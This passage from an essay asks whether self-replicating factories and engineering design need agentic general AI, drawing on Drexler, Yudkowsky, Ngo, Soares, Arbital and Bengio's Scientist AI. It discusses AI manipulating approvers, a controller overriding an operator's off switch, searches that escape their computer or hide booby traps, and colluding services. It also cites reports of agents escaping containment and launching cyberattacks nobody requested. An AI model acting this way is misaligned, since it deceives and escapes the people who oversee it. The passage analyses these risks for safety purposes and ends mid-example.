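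TERMES only partly tests building in an open world. Its robots can cope with a missing brick or a missing robot, but they are still working with a pile of standard bricks, which their rules already cover. The computer also rejects structures the robots cannot build, such as ones with passages too narrow for a robot carrying a brick. Plants and termites are better evidence because they face weather, predators and varied soil. They show that a system can build and even replicate in an open world without a planner.

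Organisms that build this way make a narrow range of products. An oak makes only oaks, and a termite colony cannot switch from mounds to bridges on demand. They also adapt slowly: an individual tree can adjust its growth to a dry summer, but a new kind of root takes many generations of natural selection. Oaks persist even though nearly all of their acorns fail, but a company whose factories weigh 100 tons each could not accept that failure rate.

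So an open world alone doesn't require a planner, but doing without one becomes much harder if people also want many different products, adaptation within hours and few losses. Even then, only some of the machines may need one. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) proposes landing a base station and four robots called "spiders" on an asteroid. In a simulation, they turn it into the framework of a space station in twelve years, building 3,000 spiders and more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment. Only the base station and the spiders have advanced processors, whose circuit boards come from Earth. The other machines follow simple mechanical programs that repeat the same task. The plan therefore gives advanced processors to about one machine in nine, though nobody has tested whether that would be enough on a real asteroid.

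### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how their environment works. The proof treats the environment as a set of states. For any state and action, there is a probability P that the action leads to a particular next state. It makes several assumptions:

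- There are finitely many states and at least two actions.
- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent always sees the complete state, and its choices involve no randomness.

The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. It is then possible to estimate each P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

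√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose we want to know how likely a repair robot is to free a jammed bolt on each attempt. We let it choose between succeeding at most k times in 100 attempts and succeeding more than k times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is about 70, the chance of freeing the bolt on each attempt is about 70%. We can infer this probability from the robot's choices whether or not anyone programmed it in.

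The estimate improves with longer goals. If P is 0.5 and the agent's failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke an assumption of the theorem, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate world model from the agents' choices.

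*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the environment. The extension for random agents requires a failure rate below one half. The paper also showed that an agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

The theorem supports a link between generality and a world model. Even if engineers train an agent only on reflexes, it will have learned how the world works by the time it becomes general enough. But Richens and colleagues note that they proved only that the world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

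The theorem doesn't apply to narrow controllers. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without revealing anything about the size of the probabilities. A fixed set of responses for a single long-term goal doesn't need much information either. If it specifies one of 5 actions in each of 20 states, it holds at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, while the environment may have as many as 1,900 independent probabilities. A controller can therefore be very good at one job with very little knowledge of how its environment works.

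The "good regulator" theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, appears to contradict this. It is best known as the claim that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it actually shows, under strong assumptions, that the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that did the same thing in every state could satisfy the theorem without being a model of the world.

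The newer theorem is also hard to apply to an open world, where conditions keep changing and nobody can list all the states. Richens and colleagues expect the requirements for general agents to be even stricter in realistic environments. Where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks and will have to learn as it works. A robot on unfamiliar ground might have to test how well the soil bears its weight before driving across it.

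The theorem leaves open whether a general system has goals of its own. The agent in the proof receives each goal from outside and could sit idle between goals. A world model could also belong to a system that only answers questions. But Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to pursue any well-defined objective, which supports Tallinn's view that a general tool is easy to turn into an agent. The theorem therefore gives some support to the claim that a general system must have a world model, but much less to the claim that it must be agentic.

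### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robots trained on large collections of examples now do some of this work in unarranged places. Many of them use a policy, a trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, tested its π0.5 policy in homes that were not in its training data. A wheeled robot with two arms tidied kitchens and bedrooms in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. No engineer had fixed the positions of the plates or programmed in the room's layout.

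Later that year the company trained a successor, π*0.6, partly on the robot's own attempts and corrections from people. It folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the new training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled throughput.

Long jobs require much greater reliability than a fifteen-minute demonstration. A robot that succeeds at 95% of its quarter-hour tasks would have only a 0.6% chance of completing 100 in a row, about 25 hours of work. Halving the failure rate would raise this to 8%. Retrying would help, as it does on a production line, if a failed attempt leaves nothing broken.

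Google DeepMind split the job between two models in Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025. One model reasons about the task, breaks it into steps and looks up information if necessary. The other turns each step into movements. If someone asks the robot to sort rubbish according to local rules, for example, the planning model can look up the rules and send the other model instructions for which object goes in which bin.

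These systems are much more general than a welding robot because they can handle unfamiliar rooms and objects. But their movement policies are only partly general, because coping with new places is different from being able to learn most tasks. A policy that can tidy any kitchen may be unable to repair a pump. Adding a model that can plan many kinds of task makes the whole system more general, though it can still do only what its hands and movement policy allow.

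They are also agentic to some degree. The Gemini pair chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without approval of each one, so it meets the definition while the task lasts. A movement policy on its own is harder to classify, because it may have learned which movements usually follow an instruction without comparing their expected results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that newer models blur the boundary between predicting the world and acting in it, because they predict future observations and actions together. This may make it harder to tell from a robot's design whether it has a planner.

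In a factory, this kind of agency can be brief. A paving robot could be told to clear a boulder, work out how to do it, clear it and then wait. It would need some understanding of boulders, but it would not need a goal that lasted beyond the job or any goal for how large the factory should become.

### Would a runaway replicator need AI?

Grey goo, the scenario in which replicators spread without limit, is the extreme case of building in an open world. Some people argue that it would require AI. A replicator that could consume almost anything would have to find, identify, extract and refine materials and make parts under constantly changing conditions. It would also have to defeat people trying to stop it. A simple machine might make many copies of itself, but people could collect and scrap them. On this view, the risk from replicators is mostly a risk from AI, whether designers supply the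 intelligence or it evolves through copying errors.

The argument is reasonable for a machine that has to use every kind of material, but a replicator doesn't have to. Algae live mainly on carbon dioxide, water and light, with small amounts of minerals. Carbon dioxide is in the air all around the planet, so they don't need to prospect for it, and every molecule reacts in the same way. In Ashby's terms, this uniformity is a constraint that already exists in the open world. An artificial replicator that relied on one abundant input could likewise spread widely using fixed responses.

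It also might not have to outwit anyone. A computer virus can repeat a fixed sequence of steps without understanding the computers it infects, because its author has already found the weakness it exploits. Covid spread around the world without a plan. Defenders of the argument can accept that simple replicators might cause a catastrophe but still argue that such replicators could not wipe out humanity, because people would adapt and fight back.

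That depends on how much time people have. Suppose a replicator and a machine designed to remove it both double in number once a day. If the machine starts ten days later from the same initial number, the replicator will outnumber it by about a thousand to one until something limits the replicator's growth. A defence built in advance could defeat a replicator that follows a fixed strategy. Without one, a fast replicator could do great harm before human intelligence made much difference. So a runaway replicator does not need AI in principle, although designing the replicator would be very difficult and might require a lot of intelligence.

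Self-copying machines could also evolve. A copying error might reduce the distance a machine travels between making copies from a kilometre to a metre, and its descendants would then crowd out the others. Over a very long time, such changes could produce more capable machines, as they did in biology. But engineers can make copying errors much less likely to survive than they are in living things. Freitas and Merkle describe design guidelines from the Foresight Institute under which a replicator encrypts its description, so that any copying error scrambles the whole description instead of slightly changing the design.

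A simple check has a similar effect. Suppose each description carries a 64-bit code that the machine recalculates before building anything. A random error has about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of leaving the code valid, or roughly 1 in 18 billion billion. Even if a million billion copies each contained an error, the expected number that passed the check would be about 0.00005. But a damaged machine could skip the check, and the check would not catch flaws that pass from one generation of physical parts to the next, so a careful design would need several independent safeguards.

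Freitas and Merkle's strongest safeguards make the replicator depend on something not found in nature. It might need a vitamin part or an artificial fuel, or it might have no complete description on board and receive each instruction by radio. A Moon factory's need for imported chips, which lets suppliers halt its growth, would then be a deliberate safety feature. These measures guard well against accidents, but a malicious designer could leave them out, so Freitas and Merkle also call for laws against building replicators that are not inherently safe, and for defences against anyone who builds them anyway.

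## Designing the machines and the process

A machine that runs without intelligence may still have needed a great deal of it to design. A bowl feeder has no sensors, but an engineer spends about a month shaping its track. The TERMES robots can build by following a few rules about the height of neighbouring bricks because researchers found the rules and a computer worked out the traffic map. Narrow control is often enough to run a factory only because somebody has already done the hard thinking. If that thinking takes an agentic general intelligence, a factory that invents new products or improves itself needs one, even if its production lines don't.

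### Design as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that powerful automated manufacturing doesn't require agentic general intelligence. The report proposes a large collection of bounded AI services instead of one superintelligent agent. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep expanding to new tasks.

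Engineering design looks like a hard case for this proposal, as Drexler acknowledged. A useful design system has to model the physical world, make plans and discuss them with people, and a dangerous agent would have the same abilities. Drexler's response was to look at the tasks that make up design work:

1. Conversation: a language system turns what people say and sketch into an informal description of the product.
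2. Specification: another system translates the description into formal requirements and back again, so that people can correct it.
3. Proposal: a generator produces candidate designs, drawing on a library of earlier ones.
4. Analysis: simulators test each candidate and score it against the requirements, including those too obvious for anyone to mention.
5. Criticism and choice: other systems screen the best designs and compare them with rival proposals, and people choose among the options.
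6. Feedback: experience with the finished product informs the next design.

Proposal and analysis form a loop that may run millions of times before anyone sees a result. Engineering departments already divide their work similarly. A single general agent would have to do the same tasks, so putting them in one black box would hide the complexity without removing it.

No system on this list has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler also expected competition between versions to keep each system on its task, because developers would discard versions that wasted effort on anything else. But this would remove only distractions that hurt performance in testing, so a tendency that does harm only once the system is in use would remain.

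### A motor for the Moon factory

Lunar soil contains so little copper that the Moon factory would have to use aluminium wire in its motors. Suppose an engineer requests an aluminium-wound motor to drive the paving robots. The conversational system prompts the engineer for how hard the robots have to push and how long they run. The specification system turns the answers into a list of requirements: at least 2 newton-metres of torque at 3,000 revolutions per minute (about 630 watts), a mass of no more than 4 kilograms, no part of the winding hotter than 180 °C, and only the 18 elements that the factory extracts. The engineer can read and correct this list before any design work starts.

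Aluminium conducts electricity about 61% as well as copper, so a winding of the same thickness has 64% more resistance and wastes 64% more power as heat. A motor that lost 50 watts with copper wire would lose 82 watts, and the Moon has no air to carry the heat away. Wire with a 64% larger cross-section would bring the loss back to 50 watts. But thicker wire takes up space that the steel core needs to carry the magnetic field, so the whole motor has to grow. The generator varies the dimensions, the simulator calculates the magnetic field, heat and mass, and the program keeps every design that no other design beats in all respects. It might end up with three:

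| Wire | Mass of motor | Heat lost | Time to wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 3.0 kg | 82 W | 280 seconds |
| Medium | 3.4 kg | 62 W | 295 seconds |
| Thick | 3.9 kg | 50 W | 400 seconds |

The program would discard a fourth design that weighed 3.6 kilograms, lost 70 watts and took 310 seconds to wind, because the medium-wire design is better on all three counts. A separate critic might then point out that lunar dust will get into the bearings, a problem missing from the requirements.

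The choice of wire also affects the production line. If the factory needs 12 motors an hour, each station on the line has 300 seconds per motor. One winding machine can keep up with thin or medium wire, but thick wire needs a second machine, which the factory must also be able to make. The system that designs the line can report this extra requirement to the system that designs the motor. The two systems can work separately because they only have to exchange a short list of times and equipment requirements.

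Calculating magnetic fields and balancing a production line are narrow tasks, but understanding what an engineer wants and noticing an overlooked problem, such as dust, are broader ones. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) use the term "intent compilation" for turning a partly specified human purpose into a form that people can inspect and that constrains what the AI then does. They argue that research on faster problem solving doesn't explain why capable models remain hard to deploy in open institutions. If the same is true of engineering, generality is needed most at the start of the process, when people explain what they want, and at the end, when they judge what they have been offered.

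### What AI has already designed

Some AI design systems already work like the loop in Drexler's scheme. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, and automatic tests run and score each new version. The best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip, and the change went into the design after checks confirmed that the circuit still gave correct results.

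The scheduling rule is a simple controller that took much more intelligence to find than it takes to run. Engineers can read it, and the data centres can apply it without a language model. Scheduling a factory is a similar problem, although factories also have to deal with worn tools and faulty parts.

People and software can share the work of designing a circuit board. In December 2025 the company Quilter reported that its software had done most of the board layout for a small Linux computer with 843 components. People decided what the circuit should contain and set the constraints, then the software placed the components and routed the connections between them. The layout took 38.5 hours of human work instead of an estimated 428, and the computer started on the first attempt.

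In both cases, people chose the problem, and the software could quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these results are a lower limit on what AI can now design. They are good evidence that useful engineering design doesn't require a system that acts in the world, but weaker evidence about a completely new kind of factory, where the simulator may be wrong about untried materials.

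### Plans that work

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky held two long online discussions about whether AI could do difficult intellectual work without becoming dangerous. Ngo thought people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. Such a system might write plans for people to look at but never carry them out itself.

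Yudkowsky asked how the system would select those plans. If it selects plans that people will approve, it is steering towards their approval, which is an event in the world, and a misleading plan may be the surest way to get approval.

Drexler answers this part of the objection in his Future of Humanity Institute report. Let p be the probability that people accept the system's advice and V the value of the result if they do. A system that tries to produce results will maximise p × V, and can raise p by manipulating people. A system that maximises V alone gains nothing from manipulation. Suppose a motor is worth 100 if built, but engineers accept an honest description of it only half the time. A worse motor is worth 70, but they accept a flattering description of it 90% of the time. Maximising p × V favours the worse motor, by 63 to 50, while maximising V favours the better one. To avoid this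 incentive to manipulate, developers have to train the system on V alone, and Drexler warned that companies competing for customers might reward appealing advice instead.

Yudkowsky argued that even if the developers got exactly what they asked for, the system would still produce plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He called this selection by outcome "consequentialism" and argued that it comes from the task, whatever kind of system performs it. He gave the example of a mindless time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips, even if that output kills its builders. On this view, the danger comes from how powerful the search is, and it makes little difference whether a person or a machine carries out the plan.

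Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, gave the example of a company-founding plan that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan must include ways to notice and get around obstacles. People who want to stop the plan are also obstacles, so it needs a special exception for them, which Soares thought went against what makes a plan effective.

A factory could have the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a design program scores control systems only by how many motors they produce. Some candidates restart any machine that stops unexpectedly, which raises output. A candidate that also restarts machines an operator has switched off scores higher still, so the program will select it. Neither the design program nor the factory controller is an agent with plans against the operator. An engineer can fix this fault by requiring the off switch to work in every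 test. Yudkowsky worries that a more powerful search would find many ways around people's wishes, and that nobody could list them all in advance.

A motor design is much less worrying than a plan for founding a company, because the motor design doesn't specify how to respond to opposition. The concern grows as people ask for more, from a motor to a production line that recovers from faults to a programme that establishes industry on the Moon whatever goes wrong. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is instead the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies. Even an accurate and honest design for a new weapon would therefore be dangerous.

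### Searching and acting

Ngo replied that making a plan differs from using plans to pursue one's own goals. Someone could ask a planner how to reach a goal in a hypothetical situation. The planner would have to reason about means and ends, but it wouldn't be trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But he argued that anyone could describe the real world to it as the "hypothetical" situation, and it would then produce real and dangerous plans without any change to its workings. Tallinn had made much the same point about tools.

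A search that only selects a plan is not an agent in the sense used here, however powerful it is, because it carries out none of the plan's steps. Yudkowsky's argument casts doubt on whether such a search is safe, which is a separate question from whether design requires an agent. He also said that very little is strictly necessary across all possible AI designs, and he was predicting which systems people are likely to build first.

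That prediction depends on how closely different abilities are connected. Ngo argued that human intelligence comes with ambition because of how humans evolved. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with one another, and each generation had to relearn most of what its parents knew. An AI trained mainly to answer questions would face much less of this pressure. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) similarly argues that we formed our intuitions about intelligence from examples that were all products of evolution.

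Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's account of the difference in training, but thought general problem-solving skills would still carry over between tasks. Humans design cars without having evolved a part of the brain for car design. A system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, unless its makers work to prevent it. Ngo then suggested training a system to spend 99% of its effort on the engineering problem and 1% on influencing the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

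The difficulty of the task also matters. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, someone asks an AI for a plan to cure cancer. Most plans that would work involve acquiring power and resources, and most ways of doing that conflict with human values, which are too complicated for a plan to be likely to respect them by chance. Reading the plans carefully may not help if the good ones are too rare. If one working plan in a million were acceptable, a batch of 100 working plans would have a 0.01% chance of containing one.

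Ngo replied by replacing the cure for cancer with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company up to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, yet chess programs search for winning moves without trying to acquire power. Ngo thought the argument probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis too. AI helped to prove that hypothesis in November 2026, without the disaster that the argument would predict if it applied to every hard problem. Difficulty alone isn't enough, so the argument needs a further premise to identify which tasks are dangerous.

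In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested that danger depends on both how hard a task is and how closely it involves the outside world. A chess program can only choose among chess moves, and a program that designs motors can only choose dimensions and materials. The motor program's simulator models wire, steel and heat but not people, so the program could design a bad motor but could not compare ways of persuading the engineer to build it. A program that planned a whole lunar industry would have to consider suppliers, governments and rivals, so its task would be much more like founding a company than playing chess.

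### Two kinds of accident

Suppose engineers ask a very capable AI to design a nanobot. The design might be a booby trap that looks like the nanobot they wanted but does something else. The AI's search for a design might also break out of the computer it runs on before it has produced one.

Difficult design work requires new ideas. To find them, an AI searching for a design may have to decide which article to reread, which possibility to follow up and whether to stop to learn more about the chemistry of boron. It is then choosing actions and setting itself smaller goals, even though its only goal is to finish the design. As long as these actions are internal, such as reading and calculating, the engineers have little to fear. But taking over more computers would also help it understand boron, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that a powerful planner will never choose such a step.

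So even a system that only returns designs may need some agency to control its own thinking. The motor program needs hardly any, since it can repeatedly vary dimensions and keep the best results. A system looking for a new manufacturing principle would probably need more. It would still count as tool AI if it acted only on its own notes and simulations, but its operators would have to confine it to those. They could do so by limiting its computing time and cutting its connections to other machines.

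Guarding against booby traps means checking the designs. Engineers can check a motor by taking it apart and running it, and for some other designs a simple program can check what a more complex one produces. Suppose the steps for making the motor with medium wire take 1,380 seconds in total, and each station has 300 seconds. Since 1,380/300 = 4.6, the line needs at least five stations. A program can try different ways of dividing the steps among stations, and use simple arithmetic like this to rule out whole groups of layouts. An AI may suggest which layouts to try first. Bad suggestions could waste time, but they couldn't make the program accept a line that breaks the rules or miscount its stations, because the AI doesn't do the arithmetic.

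Checking of this kind covers only what the engineers wrote down. A motor could pass every test and still give off a vapour that ruins nearby solar cells, because nobody thought to test for it. A nanofactory would be far harder to check, since no computer can simulate such a large system in full detail. Engineers could make checking easier by choosing designs that still work when the simulation is slightly wrong, much as bridge builders allow a margin of safety.

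### Soares's dilemma

In a 2022 essay on plans for making AI safe, Soares used this argument against AI services. He expected that dividing AI into separate services would fail, either because the services would miss "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or because one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. Soares attributed the case for services to an imaginary Drexler, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

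Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, had already described a similar trade-off, in which powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent. Ngo pointed out that many tasks don't divide neatly. Writing an essay about Drexler's ideas meant keeping an overall impression of them in mind and revising it while writing, and Ngo couldn't see how to split that between an understanding service and a writing service. People would also have to specify what each service does and how it communicates with the others, though AI systems often perform better when they learn their own internal structure. An overseer would have to combine the services for each new task, so it would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to plan far ahead.

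The motor is easier to divide than the essay, because a few numbers are enough to specify how it connects to the production line. A self-replicating factory lies somewhere in between. In the NASA closure procedure, adding one machine can change the list of parts, the materials and the power supply. But the procedure handles these connections one pass at a time, using a written list that any engineer or program can pick up. They don't have to keep the whole factory in mind, but they still have to think of the missing machines.

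Soares's claim that weak services would be irrelevant depends on what people want them for. He was asking whether people with narrow AI could end the danger from advanced AI before somebody built an uncontrollable system. Designing a factory requires much less. A better scheduling rule, for example, is useful to a manufacturer even if it does nothing to end that danger. For most manufacturing, services don't have to capture the heart of intelligence, so Soares's argument matters mainly for designs beyond the reach of ordinary engineering.

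For those designs, Drexler's scheme allows some of the services to be extremely intelligent. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he answered Soares's objection by saying that "there's no assumption that intelligence must be limited". His case depends on preventing the systems from colluding. Several systems with different knowledge and roles compete to propose designs, others compete to find flaws in them, and none remembers earlier rounds. A system trying to hide a booby trap in a design would need the critics' cooperation, but it would have no way to arrange this and no later round in which to return the favour. Drexler later developed this into the "open agency" model, in which varied AI systems propose and criticise plans and other systems carry out the chosen actions as bounded tasks.

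This answers Soares only if the critics are good enough to find the flaws and different enough from the proposer not to share its mistakes. Some people who accept the argument for a large and varied group doubt that it works for two very capable AIs debating each other.

### One model in many roles

Foundation models, which Drexler's 2019 report didn't discuss, have made that variety harder to achieve. Developers train a foundation model once on a very broad range of data and then adapt it to many tasks. Training a separate model for every task would be wasteful by comparison. If each of 1,000 design tasks needed its own $10 million model, the total would be $10 billion. A foundation model that cost $1 billion to train and $100,000 to adapt to each task would cover all of them for $1.1 billion.

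The same model might therefore talk to the engineer, propose the motor and criticise it. Each service would then have far more general ability than its task requires, and the services would probably have the same weaknesses. Suppose five critics each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only 0.03% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the flaw is one none of them can detect, all five will miss it about 5% of the time, roughly 160 times as often, and adding more copies of the same critic would hardly lower that rate.

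Drexler has acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that general agents now look easier to build than he had thought. But he points out that broad ability also makes it easier to fit a model to a focused role. For example, a general model can be used only to check motor bearings. Separate small models may also remain useful. According to *how and why to read drexler on ai*, Drexler's recent work suggests that coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks.

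Foundation models therefore weaken Drexler's prediction about how developers would build services more than they weaken his claim that design work can be divided. His case now requires either that a general model stay within its assigned role or that other parts of the process catch it when it doesn't. Ordinary engineering has many checks that don't share a language model's blind spots, such as physics simulators, measurements and people who have built motors before.

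Yudkowsky and Soares need a different premise, that the designs people want are too hard for any search that ignores people and the rest of the world. Motors, circuit boards and production schedules don't support that premise. The nanofactory might, since nobody has specified all its operations or knows what kind of thinking specifying them would take. Yudkowsky believed that designing one would involve problems different in kind from predicting how proteins fold, which a narrow AI had already learned to do. He thought an AI good only at nanotechnology might be possible, but he didn't know how to build one. Even if designing a nanofactory takes a general intelligence, that system could give its design to people and stop.

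## General systems limited in subject or in goals

Some researchers accept that designing something like a nanofactory might take a very intelligent system, but deny that it must be an unrestricted agent. One proposal is to limit the system's subject, so that it understands machines and molecules but not people. Another is to remove its goals, so that it can understand any subject but only answers questions.

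### Skilled with matter but not with minds

*Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI that is extremely good with material objects and technology but can model minds only in simple ways that its makers have approved. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. The article compares the restriction to the psychology of B. F. Skinner's day, when scientists disapproved of discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

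A behaviorist genie is still an agent, because it carries out its tasks itself. But if it cannot model its operators in detail, it will struggle to manipulate them. It would also have more trouble redesigning its own mind, and it could not simulate people so fully that the simulations were themselves conscious. Arbital describes it as one of the few ideas for a restricted AI that might be safer to build without being too weak to matter. Its makers would still have to solve most of corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown.

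Arbital outlines two ways to build such a system. In the first, the AI detects when a question about the world is turning into a question about a mind, and switches to an approved simple model. This restriction has to survive any changes the AI makes to itself. In the second, the AI uses algorithms that people fully understand, has a carefully limited set of abilities and isn't allowed to improve itself. Large language models fit neither description, because they learn from human writing and nobody designed the methods they use internally.

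People could also approve each new subject before the AI may think about it, and never approve the manipulation of programmers. This might work if the AI never got around the restriction, even by accident, but it could take a lot of checking. If the AI needed approval to model a new aspect of human behaviour every second, and each check took five minutes, 300 people would have to be checking at any moment.

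A commenter on Arbital's article doubted that the idea was worth much attention. The commenter wrote that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also argued that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and it will probably cause trouble in another way. This second objection is strong against relying on the restriction alone, but weaker against using it as one safeguard among several, because a safeguard can be worth adding even when designers expect the rest of the system to work.

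### An AI for nanotechnology alone

Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to manufacturing in an online exchange with Drexler. Yudkowsky had asked what anyone could achieve with AI systems weak enough to control. Drexler replied that such systems can still excel at engineering design tasks with limited time and resources, and recommended using them to develop and deploy powerful defensive technologies. In Drexler's scheme of AI services, other systems would look for flaws in the designs these systems produce.

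Yudkowsky thought it would be safer to build a single general AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and the one application its makers have in mind. It would start with no knowledge of AI design, its programmers or any other minds. An alarm would monitor as much of its thinking as people could read, and go off if it began to work out these subjects for itself. The makers would then have to abandon the whole line of research. If they only deleted the forbidden thoughts and carried on, others would eventually get past the alarm. An alarm that catches 95% of such thoughts has only a 36% chance of catching twenty in a row.

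Yudkowsky objected to having AIs check one another because they would need to be good at thinking about other minds and about deception. An AI that thought only about molecules would not need those skills. But he was ranking dangerous options, and he still expected the project to fail.

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about what kind of system can do the engineering. Drexler treats intelligence as a property that a system can have for a particular task, and objects to picturing every very capable system as a mind. If he is right, a system could be superhuman at designing molecular machines but have little ability to learn about people. Yudkowsky's system has general intelligence that its makers try to direct at a single subject, which is why it needs an alarm. Nobody has designed a nanofactory with either kind of system, so the disagreement remains open.

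### How people get back into the problem

It is easier to keep a subject out of a general AI's training data than to stop the AI from working it out. Data about machines, for example, contains plenty of evidence about people. Suppose the faults in a furnace's log are most common at six in the morning and two in the afternoon. The best explanation may be that workers change shifts at those times. An AI looking for the cause would have to notice that something outside the furnace follows a schedule.

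Some engineering has much less of this problem. A carbon atom behaves the same way no matter who supplied it, so an AI designing the tip of a molecular arm loses little by ignoring people. But one participant in Yudkowsky and Drexler's exchange asked how anyone could know that the technologies people want can be designed without thinking about minds.

A whole factory is harder to separate from people because operators restart its machines, suppliers decide whether to send it chips, and customers decide what it should make. Under Arbital's requirements, the AI must recognise when it is modelling a human, even indirectly through something that humans affect.

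A simple approved model of people is often enough. The factory's designers can represent a supplier as a delivery of 40 tons a year and an operator as someone who restarts a stopped line within ten minutes. The AI doesn't need to know why the supplier delivers or what the operator is thinking.

Such a model fails when people change their behaviour in response to the design. Suppose the approved model has operators responding to 98% of alarms, and the AI must choose between two sensors. One catches 90% of faults and gives one false alarm a day. The other catches 99% but gives 200 false alarms a day. The model predicts that operators would deal with 88% of faults using the first sensor and 97% using the second, so the AI chooses the second. Real operators would soon start ignoring its alarms, and if they responded to only half of them, they would deal with about 50% of faults.

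An engineer who understands operators could prevent this by setting a limit of five false alarms a day. The AI could then treat the limit as a given, like the melting point of aluminium, without having to explain it. Human behaviour would still matter, but people would account for it instead of the AI. This division of work would not work for a plan to industrialise the Moon, because no short list of numbers describes how suppliers and governments will respond to each move.

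### A scientist without goals

The other approach is to limit a system's goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that could know about every subject, including people, without having goals of its own. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI.

They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the ability to act on the world (which they call affordances), and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that the worst dangers require all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving answers. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and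 launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

The system has a world model, which proposes theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. It doesn't pick one theory and ignore the rest. It gives each theory T a probability based on how well it fits the data D and how simple it is, then averages their predictions. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is

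P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum covers all the theories. Suppose the question is whether a bearing will last a year in lunar dust. One theory of how dust causes wear has a probability of 70% and gives the bearing a 90% chance. A rival theory has a probability of 30% and gives it a 20% chance. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A system that simply trusted the leading theory would have answered 90%.

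Bengio and colleagues try to keep the system from acquiring goals by controlling how it learns. Training rewards it for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after someone uses its answers. The system also has to separate facts from claims. If a manufacturer promises in a brochure that a bearing will last ten years, the system records as fact only that the manufacturer wrote this. It then uses all the evidence, including the manufacturer's reasons for exaggerating, to judge whether the claim is true.

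A behaviorist genie would have difficulty judging that brochure, because doing so means thinking about the person who wrote it. The two kinds of restriction therefore conflict during learning, but they may be easier to combine afterwards. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general Scientist AI to train narrow ones that know only the relevant fields of science. A narrow version could then help design molecular machines without learning from documents like the brochure.

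### Asking for a factory

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a user enters a statement and the system's "Predictor" returns the probability that it is true. For example, the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

The Predictor cannot respond to "Design a factory" because it is not a statement. An engineer, an ordinary design program or some other source has to propose a design for the Predictor to judge. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) include a generator that could do this. They argue that the generator can be creative and even misleading, as long as the part that estimates probabilities is neutral. One of their sample questions is whether a spacecraft will reach orbit. One could similarly ask whether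 a factory would complete a copy of itself within a year if people built it to a particular design on a particular site.

The engineer can break the question into parts. Suppose the Predictor gives these answers for a first design:

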